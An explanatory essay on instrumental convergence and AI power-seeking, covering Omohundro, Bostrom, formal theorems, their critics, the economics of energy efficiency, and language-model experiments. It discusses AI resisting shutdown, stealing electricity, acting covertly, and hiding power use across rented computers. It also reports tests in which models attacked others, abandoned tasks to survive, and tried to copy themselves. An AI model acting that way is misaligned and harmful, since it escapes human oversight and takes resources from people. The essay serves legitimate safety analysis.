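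An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps the agent achieve its other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share several instrumental goals, including gaining resources and using them efficiently. He calls them drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

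Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. More computers would help it play better, and money would buy chess books and lessons. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it would do both if it expected to win more games that way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work.

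The robot would also value efficiency. Developing a better algorithm or chip uses resources once but brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so Omohundro expects AI systems to try to get as much as they can from each joule. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that an agent should divide its resources so that a small increase to any part of the system brings the same benefit. By the same logic, if a dollar spent on better chips brings more benefit than a dollar spent on electricity, the agent should move money into chips until an extra dollar brings the same benefit in either.

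The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people file tax returns without feeling an urge to. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI might want only to calculate the digits of pi.

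Even modest goals could give an AI reason to seek more than modest resources. Bostrom argues that an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use outside resources to plan what to do there and to defend it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, with more equipment for each round of tests. The benefit of each check shrinks quickly, but an AI that maximises expected value would continue as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

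Most agents have to give something up to acquire resources. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to gather them may not find the effort worthwhile, and that rivals may already have claimed everything within reach. His argument is therefore strongest for an AI far ahead of everyone else.

### What the theorems assume

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent's actions in each region can use or produce resources, and the agent picks the plan whose final result it values most. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that may need resources at the start but eventually replaces whatever it uses and yields new resources. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

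Suppose a region offers a "cheap lunch" and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Every optimal plan exploits the region if its resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. This can hold even if the agent cares slightly about the region. For example, if the agent can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, it will exploit the region even if the region's condition can add or remove up to 20 in value. If the region's condition can make a difference of up to 40, this result no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone.

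Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit releases one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, while flipping a bit uses one unit. Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which starts with four 0s, and is indifferent to region B, which also has four bits. Using only A, it can burn two bits to flip the other two into 1s. If it burns all of B instead, it can flip all four bits in A. An agent that cared about the 1s in B would also change that region, turning nearly every 0 there into a 1 or burning it.

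Each square metre of land on Earth receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it store roughly 10^8 joules, or about ten days of sunlight. An AI that wanted energy would therefore gain much more from covering the land with solar panels than from burning forests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy elsewhere in the solar system would not protect people, because an AI that was indifferent to them would leave the Earth alone only if exploiting it used more resources than it yielded.

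The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and how much they show depends on their assumptions. They assume that the agent always finds the best plan, which in practice would require near-omniscience. They also assume that the agent is separate from the world it acts on, and the model represents other agents only crudely.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked more generally how many goals make it best to keep options open. By "power" they mean control over the future, not the rate of energy use. A reward function scores each possible state of the world, and an agent's power in a given state is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best score it can achieve from there.

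Suppose people want to switch an agent off, which would leave it in one permanent state. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in any of three other states. A reward function gives each of the four states a random score between 0 and 1. The off state scores 1/2 on average, and the best of the other three averages 3/4. Each state is equally likely to have the highest score, so staying on is the better choice for three quarters of these reward functions.

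The proof relies on this symmetry. For any reward function that favours being off, swapping the off state's score with another state's produces a function that favours staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from perfect optimisers to many other kinds of decision-maker.

Extra electricity gives an agent more control in this sense only if it makes new outcomes possible. The result also counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely developers are to produce them. Developers do not choose goals at random, so even if most conceivable goals favour staying on and gathering resources, the ones developers choose may not.

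### From useful to worth pursuing

An agent can want a resource without pursuing it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

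Gallow tested instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and calculating which choices those desires would favour. He found that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, protect its current desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. He found no general tendency to gather resources, improve itself or survive.

Critics reply that Gallow's models omit the relevant kind of action, since nothing in them resembles acquiring resources now to use later. His finding about later choices also gives the argument some support. A charged battery or a contract for electricity can serve many purposes, so getting one often leaves an agent with more choices. But the agent may have to give up other choices to get it, and Gallow is right that whether it ends up with more choices overall depends on the case.

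*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal. Suppose an AI is certain to prove a theorem with the computer it has. A second computer doesn't promote that goal if promoting it only means making success more likely, but it does if finishing sooner also counts.

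In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims, each stronger than the last: that resources and control would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and that many would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek control without destroying every competitor.

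To show that AI systems understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research. This is good evidence that language models understand why the plan is wrong, but weak evidence about how an AI would behave with real tools and a goal that conflicts with people's interests. Omohundro's chess robot is equally weak evidence that an AI would ignore such limits, because it has a single goal and no scruples by design.

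These objections narrow the claim to AIs with a long-term goal that always benefits from more resources. Such an AI has a reason to gather resources, and it will act on that reason unless its other values and the likely drawbacks outweigh it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute control. This fits Bostrom's qualifications, because such an agent has less to fear from opposition.

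### What efficiency limits add

The amount of computation an AI can do is

$$C = \eta P t$$

where *η* is efficiency in operations per joule, *P* is power in watts and *t* is time in seconds. Power multiplied by time is energy, *E*, so *C* = *ηE*. Once efficiency reaches its ceiling, the AI can do more computation only by using more power or taking more time.

An AI far below the efficiency ceiling could improve its chips instead of seeking more energy, but each gain in efficiency would also make every joule more useful. An extra megawatt provides 10^19 operations per second at 10^13 operations per joule, and 10^21 at 10^15 operations per joule. Whether the AI then wants more or less energy depends on how much it values additional computation.

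An AI whose goal needs a fixed 10^25 operations, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4, would use 278 megawatt-hours at 10^13 operations per joule. A 1-megawatt supply would deliver that in 11.6 days. If efficiency rose 100-fold, the AI would need only 2.8 megawatt-hours, which the same supply would deliver in less than three hours. It would then have less reason to seek energy, unless it kept checking its work like the paperclip maker.

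Now suppose that the benefit keeps rising with computation. If *V*(*C*) is the value of the computation and *p* is the full cost of using a joule, measured in the same units, the AI chooses *E* to maximise

$$V(\eta E) - pE$$

For example, if value grows with the square root of computation, *V* = *a*√(*ηE*) for some constant *a*. The AI should buy energy until the last joule is worth just what it costs:

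$$\frac{a}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{E}} = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{a^2\eta}{4p^2}$$

For this kind of goal, the energy an AI wants is proportional to the efficiency of its chips, so it wants 100 times as much energy if its chips are 100 times more efficient. The table lists the results for other kinds of goal.

| How value depends on computation | Energy wanted after a 100-fold efficiency gain |
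|---|---|
| A fixed amount is enough | 1/100 as much |
| Value approaches a maximum, with a shortfall proportional to 1/*C* | 1/10 as much |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same value | the same |
| Value grows with the square root of *C* | 100 times as much |
| Value is proportional to *C* | no limit, if a joule is worth more than it costs |

Room to improve energy efficiency reduces the energy demand of an AI whose goal is nearly complete and increases the demand of one whose returns diminish slowly. Takahashi expects computing power to bring logarithmic gains on many prediction problems. That is the middle row of the table, where efficiency doesn't change how much energy the AI wants.

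AI companies currently behave as the lower half of the table describes. The efficiency of leading chips rises by about 40 percent a year, yet AI data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Much of that growth came from new customers and investment, so it reflects how people value computation rather than what an AI would want.

The ceiling matters most to an AI that still wants a large improvement after its chips have stopped getting better. In the logarithmic case, a 100-fold gain in efficiency adds two steps of value without using more energy. At the ceiling, the next two steps take 100 times as much energy, and the AI may decide that they are not worth it. A low ceiling therefore makes further progress depend on more energy, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will seek that energy.

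For now, an AI that wanted more computation would probably seek chips before power stations. Electricity is only about 7 percent of the cost of running an AI data centre, and most of the rest pays for equipment. Energy would become the main target if chips became cheap or plentiful, or if power shortages left them idle.

### Buy, trade, build or take

An AI with money could buy electricity or rent computers that someone else powers. Without money, it could offer its work in exchange or build its own supply, which requires land, equipment and either robots or people willing to help. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others includes trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder.

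In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that is indifferent to people trades with them only as long as trade yields more than force. They use this result to answer writers such as Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who argue that intelligent machines will behave ethically because cooperation benefits the machines too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that argument is reasonable while people can still resist effectively, but not once a machine is much stronger than humanity as a whole.

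At today's prices, stealing electricity would be a poor choice for an AI that could buy it. Suppose the AI's work in a data centre is worth at least what the site costs to run. Free electricity would save about 7 percent of a year's running costs, but losing the site for a year would destroy work worth at least the full year's costs. If the chance that theft leads to such a shutdown is above about 7 percent, theft would lose more than it saves on average.

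That calculation favours trade only because electricity is for sale and people can punish theft. An AI that had no money, or whose owners refused to let it expand, could not buy more electricity. An AI that wanted a large share of the world's supply would also struggle to buy it, because other buyers would bid up the price and governments would probably intervene. An AI confident that nobody could stop it would see little risk in stealing electricity.

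Omohundro (2009) argues in *Creating a Cooperative Future* that conflict also pushes rivals to spend resources that each could have put to better use. He has suggested that an agent could deter theft by storing free energy in a form that looks disordered to anyone without a secret key. If someone attacked, the owner would delete the key and leave the attacker with nothing useful, so a rival would do better to trade. Nobody has built such a store. Human defenders have the cruder option of disconnecting or destroying power stations before an attacker can use them.

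Building new power sources is slower than buying energy but may lead to less conflict, especially in space. On Earth, large-scale solar power would compete with people for land. An AI could avoid this by putting its panels in orbit. Omohundro expects resource-seeking agents to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

### Would people remain useful?

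In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that even an AI with hostile aims would probably not want to kill everyone. He expects people to keep working as "highly efficient general purpose robots" long after AI has taken most of the higher-paid intellectual jobs. He thinks cells copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the minimum energy, so no future machine could do either much more efficiently. He expects an AI that seeks control to act covertly rather than try to kill everyone, and thinks that if AI does cause human extinction, it will probably be by slowly out-competing people economically.

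However, energy efficiency is a weak reason to keep human workers. A robot that draws 1 kilowatt all year, ten times as much as a human body, would use about $880 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Proponents of an industrial explosion expect a robot to do $240,000 worth of work a year. If they are even roughly right, the robot's price and reliability matter much more than its energy use.

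People also get their energy from food, which is an inefficient way to use sunlight. Crops typically store about 1 percent or less of the sunlight they receive, whereas solar panels turn 20 to 25 percent into electricity. The land that feeds a person who uses 100 watts could therefore supply at least 2 kilowatts of electricity. The efficiency of human cells does not guarantee that human labour will remain valuable, although it will while robots are scarce, expensive or clumsy, which could be a long time.

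### Large power needs are hard to hide

A critic of Cannell's post argued that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied that a 1-gigawatt power plant could run about a million GPUs, in a data centre that would probably cost over 100 billion dollars. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of a model trained there could easily disempower humanity.

Data centres of that size, such as Amazon's New Carlisle site, now exist, so an AI would no longer have to build one. But the site depends on transformers, cooling equipment, fuel or grid power, and staff to make repairs. An AI that drove the staff away would have to replace their work quickly, while letting them stay would give them many chances to shut it down.

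A site that large is also hard to hide from its electric utility, let alone from a government looking for it, because it usually needs a grid connection and gives off a lot of heat.

More efficient chips would weaken this safeguard by making an AI's power use harder to notice. If chips reached the CMOS limit, about 150 times Rubin's efficiency, work that takes a gigawatt today would need about 7 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories use. An AI could also spread its work over thousands of rented computers, none of which would draw unusual amounts of power. So efficiency limits help people detect an AI mainly if it needs far more computation than it can get from computers already running for other purposes.

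### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun testing whether language models pursue resources or survival without being told to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami let models control characters in a simple simulated world. Each character used energy and died when it ran out. The characters could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another.

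When energy was plentiful, the characters often shared it and reproduced, but when it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 percent of cases. In another test, the researchers told the models to fetch treasure. All of them obeyed when the route was safe, but only 33 percent did when it crossed deadly poison.

Other researchers use written scenarios. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to maximise a reward with models trained mainly on human feedback. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) ran the first paper's scenarios on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and added a short instruction to each prompt. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 82 percent of scenarios when the instruction encouraged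 it and in 3 percent when the instruction discouraged it.

The difference between 82 and 3 percent suggests that this behaviour depends heavily on the prompt and is not a fixed aim. The poison test is more troubling because the models gave up an assigned task to keep their characters alive. However, they may have been imitating stories and games in which characters fight for food and avoid death.

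These experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI would seek electricity. "Energy" in the simulated world was a number that kept a character alive, and gaining more of it gave the model no extra computation. In a more direct test, researchers would give an AI agent a long task, a limited computing budget and several ways to increase that budget, some of them forbidden. They could then vary the efficiency of its hardware and see whether it sought more or less electricity.

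### Saving energy for a colder universe

The Landauer limit falls over very long periods because the radiation that fills space cools as the universe expands. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that a civilisation that wanted to maximise its computation should gather resources early and use them late.

They proposed this as an explanation for why astronomers see no signs of aliens, who might be waiting for a colder era.

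Space is now at 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, the Landauer limit allows one joule to erase about 4 × 10^22 bits. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, its temperature will eventually level off at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, and one joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

The wait would last more than a trillion years, because temperature falls in proportion to the universe's expansion and a 10^30-fold expansion will take that long. Meanwhile, stars are burning their fuel and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. A patient agent would therefore have a strong reason to collect matter and energy soon, even if it planned to use almost none of it for a trillion years.

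Only an extremely patient agent would wait to compute. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.2 trillion years is a return of about 6 billionths of one percent a year, so an agent that discounted the future any faster would rather compute now. Impatience might not stop it from gathering resources, though. Bostrom points out that an agent discounts the resources a future expedition would use as well as its benefits, so an expedition that is worthwhile when it sets out is worthwhile however far in the future that is.

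In a 2019 comment on the paper, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the argument for waiting. They found that Sandberg and his co-authors had assumed that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the background radiation. That may be true in the distant future, but the universe today contains vast systems far from maximum entropy that could absorb the computer's entropy instead.

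The number of bits a computer can erase need not depend on temperature. A computer with a supply of blank memory can clear a used bit by swapping its contents with those of a blank bit, which takes on the disorder. A trillion blank bits can clear a trillion used bits, whether the surroundings are at 3 kelvin or almost absolute zero. Other ordered systems can also be used this way, ideally erasing one bit for each bit of order used up, and waiting for the surroundings to cool does not improve that rate.

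So a civilisation does not have to sleep for a trillion years to avoid wasting its resources. The reason to gather them early largely survives the rebuttal, because order is limited and natural processes are destroying it. Every star that shines into empty space uses up order that a computer could have used, now or later.
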